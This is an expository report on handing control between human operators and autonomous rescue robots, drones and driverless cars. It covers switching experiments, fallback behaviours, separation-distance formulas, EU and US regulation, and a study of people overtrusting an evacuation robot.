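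In a driving experiment, researchers for *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave 37 people time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds to take control. The participants were busy with another task when the request came as a sound and a message with a countdown, and they took control by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A fire service can use the same method with its own robot by giving the operator a plan to mark up, sounding the request without warning, and timing how long the operator takes to say correctly where the robot is and what lies ahead of it. The operator will probably take longer than a driver, who sits in the vehicle and faces the road.

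### Takeover requests for drone operators

Boonyard and colleagues (2025) describe a more basic problem with firefighting drones. A drone's software may detect something unusual, such as a sudden rise in temperature, without making clear whether the operator should take control. Deciding whether the message is a report or a request then takes time that the drone may need.

Boonyard and colleagues recommend that the robot request a handover with a combination of a visible signal, a sound and a vibration. The signal should become more urgent as conditions worsen, and include a countdown and a display of the software's confidence in its sensor data. They based these proposals on interviews, field trials and research on other automated systems, but did not test them in an experiment. Since spoken messages tend to overload firefighters, a request should probably use sound only to get attention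 and give the reason in a few words. For example, "Drop ahead, 5 metres" immediately gives the operator part of the picture, whereas after "manual control required" the operator still has to work out the whole situation.

Boonyard and colleagues also point to two projects designed for drone operators. In 2024, Gundappa and colleagues worked on takeover requests that combine speech with icons. In 2025, Hinss, Brock and Roy presented a proof of concept that detects an operator's mental fatigue from brain activity and adapts visual alerts to it. Fatigue can slow handovers, but the method requires electrodes on the scalp.

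### Letting the operator decide when to switch

Every handover takes some time and attention, so switching during a mission may not be worthwhile. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) tested whether it is, using a simulated robot in a maze of 11 by 13.5 metres. Participants had to get the robot to the far end and back using only a camera picture and a map.

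On each leg, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings in one part of the maze, which made it worse at driving itself. In another part, they gave the participant ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the shapes were the same. They told participants to put the cards first and drive only if they could manage both.

Twenty-three people provided usable data. Each drove the robot through the maze three times: once by joystick only, once by clicking destinations on the map, and once with a button that let them switch between the two, which is called human-initiative control. Human-initiative control was the fastest, at 414 seconds on average, compared with 430 for the joystick and 484 for the map. When people could switch, they had 0.57 collisions on average, about as few as with the map alone (0.61) and far fewer than with the joystick alone (2.43).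 Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were trying to drive and do the cards at the same time.

The advantage over the joystick was therefore mainly in safety, since 16 seconds is only about 4% of the time. Participants' workload ratings for switching fell between those for the other two modes. They said deciding when to switch was "more stressful and demanding" than leaving the robot to drive but also "more fun", and many preferred switching.

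The maze was particularly well suited to switching control because the operator and the robot never had problems in the same place. In a burning building, smoke can block the robot's laser while a radio call distracts the operator. The participants had also passed a training course in all three versions, without collisions and with both disturbances present, so the result applies to people who have practised handing over control, not just driving.

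### Software that can also switch

Human-initiative control fails if the operator is too busy to notice that the robot needs help. Chiou and colleagues therefore built a mixed-initiative switcher. Its software has to estimate from the robot's motion whether the current driver, person or machine, is performing poorly.

It does this with an "expert", a second route planner that runs during the mission. The expert uses a map without unexpected obstacles or sensor noise and calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed:

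e = expert speed − actual speed

If the expert suggests 0.30 metres a second and the robot is moving at 0.25, the error is 0.05. A robot that stands still has an error of only 0.1, although its top speed is 0.4, because the motors' limits keep the expert from suggesting a change of more than 0.1 at a time.

A robot often slows briefly at a corner, and the software should ignore that. It therefore smooths the error, so that each new value counts for 6% and the previous average for 94%:

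E(t) = 0.06 × e(t) + 0.94 × E(t−1)

In the first version, the software switched whenever this smoothed error exceeded 0.07 metres a second. If the average starts at zero and the robot then stands still, the smoothed error after n updates is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94^n). That gives 0.069 after 19 updates and 0.071 after 20, so the software switches at the twentieth update. At an assumed ten updates a second, that would take two seconds. A robot that is steadily 0.07 metres a second too slow never triggers a switch, because the average approaches the threshold without passing it.

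Chiou and colleagues found both numbers by replaying the recordings from 2016. They tried different combinations until the software's switches came closest to the moments when operators had switched. But when they tested this version on a few people, it switched far too often and got in the operators' way.

The researchers describe the software as oversensitive to drops in performance. A single threshold also does not account for the reason for a drop. The maximum error is the same whether an operator is backing the robot out of a corner or has left it standing. The software also switched regardless of who was in control, so at a gap where both person and robot were slow, it could have passed control back and forth. Copying the operators may have added to the problem. They switched about ten times a run, and the researchers later concluded that people often switch out of habit or preference,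 whereas the software should step in only when needed.

The second version replaced the threshold with three rules:

1. If the error is small or medium, leave control where it is.
2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave control where it is.

The rules use fuzzy logic, so an error can belong partly to two categories. At 0.07 metres per second, an error is 67% "medium" and 25% "large", so the first rule outweighs the second and nothing happens. On the published figures, "large" overtakes "medium" at about 0.074, which a stationary robot reaches after 22 updates instead of 20. The fuzzy categories alone therefore changed the timing very little, and the reversing rule probably mattered more. After each switch, the software also restarts its average and cannot switch again for a couple of seconds.

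### A simulated maze and a real building

Chiou and colleagues first tested the new version in the same simulated maze, with the same noise and the same kind of cards. Sixteen of the original participants came back after seven months. Each drove once with mixed-initiative control and once with a version in which only the software could switch. The researchers compared these runs with the same people's human-initiative runs from 2016.

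| Simulated maze, averages for 16 people | Only the operator switches | Operator or software switches | Only the software switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time for one set of cards | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Mixed-initiative control was 44 seconds faster than human-initiative control, and people did the card task about as quickly as when they had no robot to look after. The differences in time and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in collisions were not.

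It is unclear how much the software contributed to this. Everyone had done the human-initiative run first, so they knew the maze and the task better by the time they used the new system. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the mixed-initiative runs. It may still have helped, because operators could turn to the cards without worrying that the robot would stand idle. One participant said that if they neglected the robot completely, "at least it will do something meaningful".

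The second experiment removed the problem of order by varying the sequence of control modes from person to person. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part before, drove a real robot through a corridor, two offices and an open space at the University of Birmingham. Each did the course with teleoperation, human-initiative control and mixed-initiative control. They had to find a victim and a hazard sign in each of three areas. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear represented a dead one. After each area, they sketched their findings and the robot's route on a floor plan, as rescue teams often ask operators to do.

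A box that was not on the map narrowed one office door, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

| Real building, averages for 12 people | Teleoperation | Only the operator switches | Operator or software switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Errors on the floor plan | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
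| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches | none | 9.1 | 15.1 (3.4 by the software) |

Human-initiative control was 38 seconds faster than teleoperation, a significant difference. Mixed-initiative control fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. With 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't prove that the software made things worse. But the clear advantage from the simulation did not carry over to a real robot.

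Chiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a conflict for control, in which the operator and the software keep taking control back from each other. Some operators had given the robot the centre of the room as its goal, but drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software detected that the robot had stopped making progress towards the goal and switched to autonomous driving. The operator, who had not finished reading, switched back. The same happened while people were manoeuvring past the box. The pause of a couple of seconds after each switch did not prevent these conflicts, because the manoeuvres lasted longer.

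The number of switches supports this explanation. Operators and software together switched 15 times a run, compared with 9 when only the operator could switch. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). But the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already slow, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Many participants generally trusted the software and had seen it switch sensibly, but felt it restricted their driving and was intrusive at times. Others found it unnecessary because pressing the button was easy enough.

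### Who should be allowed to switch

Human-initiative control best suits a trained, attentive operator whose aims change during the task. Someone looking for survivors will stop for a noise, go back for a second look or push up against a door to see round it. Software that measures progress towards a fixed point registers all of this as bad driving. Human-initiative control also did well in the simulated maze and the real building, whereas mixed-initiative control did so only in the simulation.

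Mixed-initiative control is most useful when the operator cannot switch modes. The radio link may drop while the operator is steering, or the operator may have to help a casualty and leave the robot in a corridor that is filling with smoke. If the software then drives the robot to its goal, it saves minutes and may save the robot. Chiou and colleagues give this as a reason to have such software even if it is no faster in normal use, but they did not test this claim. The software needs a map, a goal that is still correct and a route the robot can manage. A crew is more likely to have these in an intact industrial plant than in a collapsed building.

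Chiou and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the conflict. The software could predict where the operator is trying to go, or take into account whether the operator is tired or busy. It could also give the reason for a switch and negotiate it with the operator, who could refuse if in the middle of a manoeuvre. The Idaho team has already used a simple form of this by making its robot ask for permission before it freed itself.

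A crew can get much of the benefit with a rule based on joystick use. While the operator is moving the joystick, the software may only propose a switch. If nobody has touched it for, say, 20 seconds and the robot is standing still, the software may take over and announce the switch. This would have prevented the conflicts over the hazard signs if the operators kept steering, but an operator who stops for half a minute to read a sign would still lose control. A "hold" button would let the operator keep control in that case. Nobody has tested this particular rule, so a crew should try it in an exercise first.

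### A driverless car at an apartment explosion

Responders may also have to take control of a robot that belongs to someone else. On 28 May 2026, a gas explosion and fire destroyed much of an apartment complex in the Oak Cliff district of Dallas and killed three people. An empty Waymo driverless taxi stood sideways in a street near the scene. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes what followed from body camera footage.

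Jonathan Banda, a deputy constable, told the car several times to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel. The car then connected him to a remote assistant, and he explained that there was a fire round the corner. The car stood for more than 30 seconds before the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to move the car himself. The assistant first asked for his agency and badge number, and then Banda got in and drove the car out of the street. Audacy reports that the company had unlocked the car remotely. The exchange took about three and a half minutes.

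Waymo disputes that the car was in the way. It told KERA News that the car was completing a three-point turn and giving way to traffic, and that other vehicles passed unimpeded throughout. Even if Waymo is right, an officer who wanted the car moved took over three minutes to get control of it.

Most of the delay came from signalling and deciding who could take control. Banda noticed the need at once, but he had no quick way to tell the car. The assistant had to learn about the fire from him, and it asked for identification only after the remote attempt had failed. Some check makes sense, because otherwise anyone could drive the car away, but the assistant could have asked for the badge number in the first 30 seconds.

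Responders moved a car faster in Austin that March. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer scanned a code on the side of the car, as Waymo's guide for responders instructs, and could get in after about 30 seconds. He needed nearly another minute to switch off the autonomous driving, with help from Waymo's staff, and move the car into a garage. Meanwhile, the ambulance crew looked for another route. Knowing about the code may have saved time, although two incidents are not enough to prove it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Dallas was still working out its procedures for such cars that month, while San Antonio's police and fire departments already had training and a quick-reference guide.

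Waymo told a US senator that its remote assistants answer a car's requests for guidance and do not control it directly, so responders should not expect them to drive a car away. Axios reports about 70 assistants on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but it may not be when a large fire stops several cars in the same few streets at once.

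The rules have since become stricter, but they differ between states:

- **Texas:** Since 28 May 2026, the day of the explosion, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, as San Saba News' *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements* reports. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company must certify that it has given the state a plan for how emergency crews should interact with its vehicles.
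- **California:** California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the new duties. Companies must give responders access to a manual override and answer their calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of the message. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026. The rules also require a visual indicator that the driving system is engaged, according to Inside Global Tech, so that a responder can see who has control.
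- **Federal:** The US road safety regulator has issued a warning but no new rule. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, it describes a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking crews. It told developers to fix the problem and threatened to use its existing powers against those that don't.

California's time limits would have helped only partly in Dallas. The 30-second limit applies to answering a call, but much of the delay in Dallas came after the assistant had answered. The two-minute limit starts only when an official has closed the area, which may not have happened in the first minutes after an explosion. An incident commander can save time by having the dispatcher send the closure message with the first alarm, and by assigning one person at the scene to deal with driverless cars. Crews should also check whether they can drive round the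 car.

### How handovers fail

An observer can use this checklist during an exercise or a mission, because most of the failures are visible to someone watching the operator and the screen.

| Failure | How it shows | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices that control should change | The robot stands still or repeats a movement while the operator does something else | Tell the operator; add an alert for lack of progress |
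| The request doesn't get through | A message stays on the screen unanswered, or the operator takes it for a routine report | Say it aloud; use sound and a visible signal together |
| The request comes too late | The operator's first action is an emergency stop or a sharp turn | Lower the speed, or have the robot slow down when it asks |
| The new operator doesn't know the situation | The first command sends the robot the wrong way, or the operator asks where it is | Stop the robot and go through the map before moving again |
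| The robot has an old goal or map | It turns back towards a finished area or a hazard that the operator has just avoided | Take control, update the goal and mark the hazard |
| Nobody has control | The robot ignores the joystick, or each operator thinks the other is steering | Stop the robot and have one person say "I have control" |
| Operator and software both want control | The level of autonomy changes back and forth within seconds, and the operator keeps pressing the button | Let only the operator switch until the manoeuvre is over |
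| The new driver can't solve the problem either | The same fault returns soon after every switch | Choose another route or withdraw the robot |
| The operator takes over without need | The operator steers by hand along a clear corridor, and sightings of victims wait for review | Ask for the reason; if there is none, give the driving back |
| A responder can't take control of someone else's vehicle | The responder talks to the vehicle, pulls at the wheel or looks for a telephone number | Use the company's code or emergency line and have identification ready |

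## Safety conditions when people are near or the robot fails

A handover protects people only if somebody takes control in time. If the radio link has dropped or the operator is busy with a casualty, the robot itself has to avoid hurting anyone. Before the mission, the crew therefore needs to decide what conditions must be met for the robot to act by itself near people, and what it will do if those conditions are no longer met.

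*Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups with 23 people from British and Spanish fire and rescue services. Participants described first making quick safety checks, such as whether the structure was sound and where the exits were. A robot needs similar checks, and its software has to repeat them throughout the mission, because thickening smoke or a person opening a door can change the results within seconds.

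### Conditions for acting alone

| Condition | What the software checks | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's position is known | Whether separate measurements agree, such as the turning of the tracks and the laser's view of the walls | Both can be wrong at once: tracks slip on a wet floor, and a long bare corridor looks the same to a laser at every point |
| The link works, or the crew has tested what the robot does without one | How long ago the last message from the controller arrived | Messages may still arrive while the camera picture is frozen |
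| The battery can get the robot out | The energy needed for the way back, recalculated from current use | A route that has become blocked, or a sudden headwind |
| The robot is inside its permitted area | Its position, with a margin for error, against boundaries on the map | A crew that has moved since someone drew the boundary |
| Someone can stop the robot | The stop circuit before the start, and its signal during the mission | Whether the people beside the robot can find the button |
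| The sensors can see people | How far the cameras and laser can see at the moment | Someone lying under debris |

The boundary check has to allow for braking as well as for errors in position. Suppose the operator has closed off one end of a warehouse because a crew is working there. The robot drives at 1.0 metre a second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and needs 0.4 metres to brake, so it travels 0.6 metres before stopping. If its estimated position may be wrong by 2 metres, the check has to trigger when that estimate is still 2.6 metres from the boundary.

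Limits can also cause faults, as happened at Kilauea when an altitude limit was left over from an earlier flight. Reading out the active limits before each launch would take a few seconds and catch this kind of mistake.

A drone's software has to use the actual wind to calculate how much battery the return flight needs, and add a reserve for landing, because a fixed battery warning can come too late. In an invented example, a drone flies at 10 metres a second in still air and uses 3% of its battery a minute. With a wind of 5 metres a second behind it, it covers 3 kilometres in 3 minutes 20 seconds and uses 10%. Flying back against the wind at 5 metres a second takes 10 minutes and uses 30%. If the drone turned back from that distance only at a 25% warning, it would come down half a kilometre short.

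To check the link, the controller can send the robot a short message ten times a second. If the robot treats two seconds without a message as a lost link, then at 1 metre a second it travels 2 metres before it reacts. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but cause more needless stops in a building with patchy reception.

A remote stop button is safest if the robot stops whenever it loses the button's signal, because a broken radio then stops the robot too. But such a robot cannot keep searching where concrete blocks the signal, and if the crew lets it continue without a link, nobody outside can stop it. Participants in Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues' studies preferred to keep a person involved in decisions, and Baydemir (2026), reviewing technology for finding and fighting wildfires, also leaves approval, override and safety authority with operators. Neither arrangement is possible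 while the link is down. A reasonable rule is to let the robot continue alone only where the crew has confirmed that nobody is present, or where its speed and force are too low to injure anyone.

Checking whether people are near is especially hard because a detector that finds nobody may be failing to detect someone who is there. Baydemir lists several causes, including smoke and "thermal crossover", in which an object and its surroundings reach about the same temperature and the object disappears from the heat image. A wall warmed to body temperature could hide a person this way. The software should therefore test the sensors' current range, for example by checking that the laser still detects a wall at a known distance, and treat any space beyond that range as if someone were in it.

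*Robotics and Autonomous Systems in Public Realm* (Duca, Russo and Sangermano, 2024) lists several sources of danger, including control failures, entry into forbidden areas, the unexpected start of an autonomous mode, and incomplete or faulty updates. Before starting the robot, the crew should confirm that it is running the software version they trained with. It should start driving itself only after a deliberate action by the operator.

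### Fallback states

When a condition is no longer met and nobody answers a takeover request, the robot enters its fallback state. Manufacturers often set the same fallback for every situation, usually stopping for ground robots and returning to the launch point for drones, but no fallback is safe everywhere.

| Fallback state | Works well | Can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay | On a level floor with room to pass | On a staircase or in a doorway, where the robot blocks the way out |
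| Cut the power | When a track or arm is pressing on someone | On stairs, where a legged robot collapses and may fall on people below |
| Back out along the same route | When nobody has entered behind the robot | When firefighters and hoses are in the corridor behind it |
| Hover | During a short dropout in clear air | Under a helicopter about to drop water, or when the battery is low |
| Land at once | Over empty, open ground | Over people, a road or the fire |
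| Return to the launch point | When the crew has kept the route clear | When the route crosses a helicopter's path, or the launch vehicle has moved |
| Continue the task | In a space that the crew has confirmed is empty | Near people, because nobody can stop the robot remotely |

Stopping on a staircase protects anyone directly in front of the robot but may trap everyone above it. If the robot's sensors and drive still work, it should continue slowly to the next landing and stop against the wall. If its sensors have failed, it has to stop where it is, so a commander should not send a robot that cannot be lifted or pushed aside up the only staircase in use.

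Drones commonly climb to a preset height before they fly home, to clear trees and buildings. Over a wildfire, that climb can take a drone from a few dozen feet above the ground up to the height at which helicopters approach. It may be safer for the drone to descend and land in an area that has already burned. The operator has to select that area before takeoff and update it as crews move, because nobody can change it once the drone loses its control link.

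On a water-cannon robot, stopping the tracks and stopping the water are separate decisions. Shutting the valve exposes firefighters working behind the spray to heat, but leaving it open may knock them over if the nozzle has swung towards them. The plan should set a separate fallback for each of the tracks, the nozzle and the valve.

A driverless taxi's fallback can suit its passengers but not the responders outside. Duca and colleagues cite incidents that San Francisco reported in 2023, in which driverless taxis obstructed emergency scenes, interfered with fire equipment and delayed crews. California's 2026 rules on manual overrides and area closures address this problem.

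The available fallbacks also depend on what has failed. A robot that no longer knows its position cannot return to a chosen point, and a drone that has lost satellite positioning may drift while it hovers. One possible sequence for a small tracked robot in a building, with invented times, is:

1. If the robot touches someone or anyone presses its stop button, it stops and releases any pressure.
2. If the link drops while it is on stairs or in a doorway, it moves slowly to the nearest place where people can get past.
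3. It waits there for 30 seconds in case the link returns.
4. If the operator has marked the route behind it as closed to people, it backs up for at most 60 seconds towards the last place where it had a link.
5. It stops against a wall, turns on a flashing light and stays there.

The crew can use the time limit in step 4 to work out how far away the robot can be. At 0.4 metres a second, it travels no more than 24 metres in 60 seconds. Without a limit, a crew entering the building ten minutes later could meet the robot almost anywhere. The permission in step 4 should also expire after a few minutes, since the operator cannot withdraw it during a dropout.

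A cable avoids radio dropouts but can fail too. In October 2011, the Japanese robot Quince lost its communication cable inside one of the Fukushima reactor buildings, and its operators had to leave it there. Its builders added a radio connection to the next two Quinces so that if one robot's cable broke, the other could relay signals to it. A stronger cable could still have snagged, leaving the operators with no other way to reach the robot.

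### How far a moving robot must stay from people

Factories use a formula for the distance between a moving robot and a person. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set it out in ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. In words, it is:

separation distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances

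Reaction time is the time between a person coming too close and the robot starting to brake, and stopping time is how long the robot then takes to come to a standstill. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and the distance an arm or hand can reach past a sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.

Suppose a person walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the specification's default when the person's movement isn't measured. The robot drives at 1.0 metre a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds, and then needs 0.8 seconds and 0.4 metres to stop. The allowances total 0.3 metres.

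- The person walks 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 1.6 metres.
- The robot travels 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2 metres before it brakes.
- It travels another 0.4 metres while braking.
- The allowances add 0.3 metres.

The total is 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.5 metres. If the person comes any closer while the robot is moving at this speed, the robot may hit them before it can stop. Nearly two-thirds of the distance comes from the person's movement, so quicker braking helps mainly by giving the person less time to keep walking.

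The table changes one part of the example at a time and assumes that the robot always brakes equally hard.

| Situation | Person's movement | Robot's movement, including braking | Allowances | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 2.5 m |
| Robot drives at 0.5 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |
| Robot drives at 0.25 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.08 m | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
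| Smoke lengthens the reaction time to 1 s | 2.9 m | 1.4 m | 0.3 m | 4.6 m |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 3.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 3.9 m |

A robot cannot keep these distances in a narrow, smoky corridor. If the corridor is 1.5 metres wide and the robot 0.7 metres wide, someone squeezing past has at most 0.8 metres, even if the robot is right against the wall. The robot would have to stop for everyone who passes, and would then block nearly half the width of the escape route. If smoke also limits the sensors to 1 metre, a robot driving at 1.0 metre a second detects a person 1.5 metres too late.

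A crew can still lower the robot's speed. With 1 metre of visibility, the example robot would have to drive at about 0.25 metres a second, so a 30-metre corridor would take two minutes instead of 30 seconds. That may be acceptable for a search robot but too slow for one carrying a casualty away from a fire.

Another option is to lower the robot's force. ISO/TS 15066 allows contact between robots and people if force and pressure stay below limits set for each part of the body. A light robot with a soft bumper and weak motors might meet these limits. For a heavy robot, driving slowly is not enough. A 1.3-tonne robot moving at 0.25 metres a second carries about 41 joules of energy, nearly three times the 15 joules of a 30-kilogram robot moving at 1.0 metre a second. The heavier robot can also keep pushing after it has pinned someone against a wall.

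Heavy robots therefore need their own zone. The crew can leave the corridor and report that it is clear, let the robot drive through, and return only after the operator confirms that it is parked. This takes time, and trapped residents will not know about the arrangement. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues report that fire services already use radio tags to track firefighters. Such tags might also help a robot detect crew members through smoke, but residents will not be wearing them.

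### ISO standards

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. These are the most useful for judging a response robot:

- **ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2** cover industrial robots and the workplaces built around them. The 2025 edition took in the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 on separation and contact.
- **ISO 13482** (2014) covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that move among people who are not trained workers. It excludes flying robots and robots for military or "public force" use.
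- **ISO 12100** sets out how to assess and reduce the risks of a machine, and **ISO 13850** covers emergency stops.
- **ISO 21384-3** covers operating procedures for drones.

None of these standards was written for a robot in a burning building. Compliance with ISO 10218 is evidence about a robot's safety in a workplace with level floors, trained staff and clear air. A fire service should identify which of the standard's assumptions fail in smoke, then test the robot in those conditions.

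### European Union rules

In the EU, the rules depend on what the software does and on whether the robot drives or flies. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Its *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A stop button that leaves a robot blocking the only staircase would be hard to defend under that wording.

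These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include some emergency services, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

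The European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and its *Essential Services* gives examples for emergency work. Wildfire software is high-risk if it predicts the fire's path and automatically sends out crews, or if it clearly recommends where to send them, but not if it only forecasts the fire's spread. A commander's display that shows casualties' locations by combining readings from firefighters, rescue robots and drones falls within a listed use but is exempt because it only organises facts. This reason would no longer apply if the display also ranked the casualties. The examples do not settle whether launching water-dropping drones with no crew on board counts as sending out an emergency service.

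Software that steers a ground robot or detects people in its way falls mainly under the rules for machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) excludes aircraft and machines specially designed for military or police purposes, but not those designed for fire services. A tracked robot built for firefighters is therefore covered, while one designed for soldiers and lent to a fire service may not be. A fire service that builds a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer. Adding self-driving software to a robot it bought may count as a "substantial modification" if the change creates a new danger that requires extra protection.

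According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the regulation replaces the machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* reports that new machines will then have to identify the software they need to run safely and record every intervention in that software, including authorised ones. This record would help a crew check whether an update had changed its robot since the last exercise.

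The regulation's technical annex also requires autonomous mobile machines, "where relevant", to have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor the machine remotely and stop it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. This makes sense in a warehouse, but read strictly, it would prevent a rescue robot from continuing its search after losing its link. Being able to continue is one of the main reasons to give the robot autonomy. A buyer should ask the manufacturer how it has interpreted this requirement.

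The July 2026 amendment also moved the AI Act's technical requirements for machines into the machinery rules. The Commission must add matching requirements, including human oversight, so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For drones, the amendment requires the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components.

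| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk AI rules for listed uses, such as dispatching fire crews |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk AI rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

During a declared crisis, a service may also receive machines that have not gone through the usual process for sale in the EU. According to IBF Solutions, these are labelled as a "crisis-relevant product" and have no CE mark, the manufacturer's usual sign that a product meets EU requirements. A commander who sees that label should keep the robot farther from people until the crew has tried it out.

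### US rules for drones beyond the pilot's sight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones of up to 55 pounds under a rule called Part 107. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* explains that Part 107 generally prohibits flights beyond the pilot's sight, so operators have needed individual waivers or exemptions. A public fire department can also fly as a government operator under Part 91, the general flight rules, with the FAA's authorisation. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the FAA is trying to replace case-by-case permissions with standard procedures for public safety missions.

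In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine for operators with a permit or certificate. On 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under government review. Until a final rule takes effect, fire departments need the existing approvals for these flights.

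The proposal fits some emergency flights better than others. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from designated sites with controlled access, within boundaries approved by the FAA. A drone kept on a fire station roof could meet these conditions, but a team that tows its drones to a wildfire and launches them from the roadside might still need a waiver.

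Ryan reports that the proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield, in some circumstances, to drones flying under Part 108. There are exceptions near airports and heliports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Drones can detect an aircraft that broadcasts its position much more easily than one that does not. Over a fire, however, a helicopter pilot looking through smoke for a place to drop water has little chance of seeing a small drone in time to avoid it. The FAA asked for more comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

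In January 2025, a man flew a drone more than 2 kilometres towards the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and lost sight of it. The drone hit a firefighting aircraft and made a hole in its wing. The aircraft landed safely but was grounded for repairs, and the man later pleaded guilty to flying unsafely. He was not part of the response, but a fire department's own drone could do the same damage if its link failed. Whatever the final rule allows, a commander should have drones give way to every crewed aircraft at the scene and should agree with the helicopter crews where a drone will go if it loses contact.

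## Robots that guide evacuees and assess casualties

A robot that keeps a safe distance from people can still harm them by sending them the wrong way. Crews can train with a robot and learn where it fails, but a hotel guest facing a smoky corridor has only seconds to decide whether to follow one. An injured person may have no say in whether a robot examines them, and its assessment may affect how soon a medic comes.

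### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire alarm for people who did not know the study was about emergencies. Each participant first followed a wheeled robot, driven by a hidden researcher, to a conference room to fill in a survey. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot went into the wrong room and circled before it reached the right one.

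*Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (World Economic Forum, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers waited until the participant had closed the conference room door, then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot standing in the smoke, lit up in red, with white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs hung over the doorway they had come in by.

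All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Most said afterwards that they had trusted it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers were worried because people "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after seeing it make mistakes.

The researchers then tested worse robot failures with a few more people. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. Most people still followed its directions once the alarm went off. In another version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people either headed for the dark room or stayed beside the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in.

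People who followed the robot may not have trusted it blindly. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, so walking away from it was reasonable, and in the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit. Responses to the dark room are harder to explain this way, but very few people faced it.

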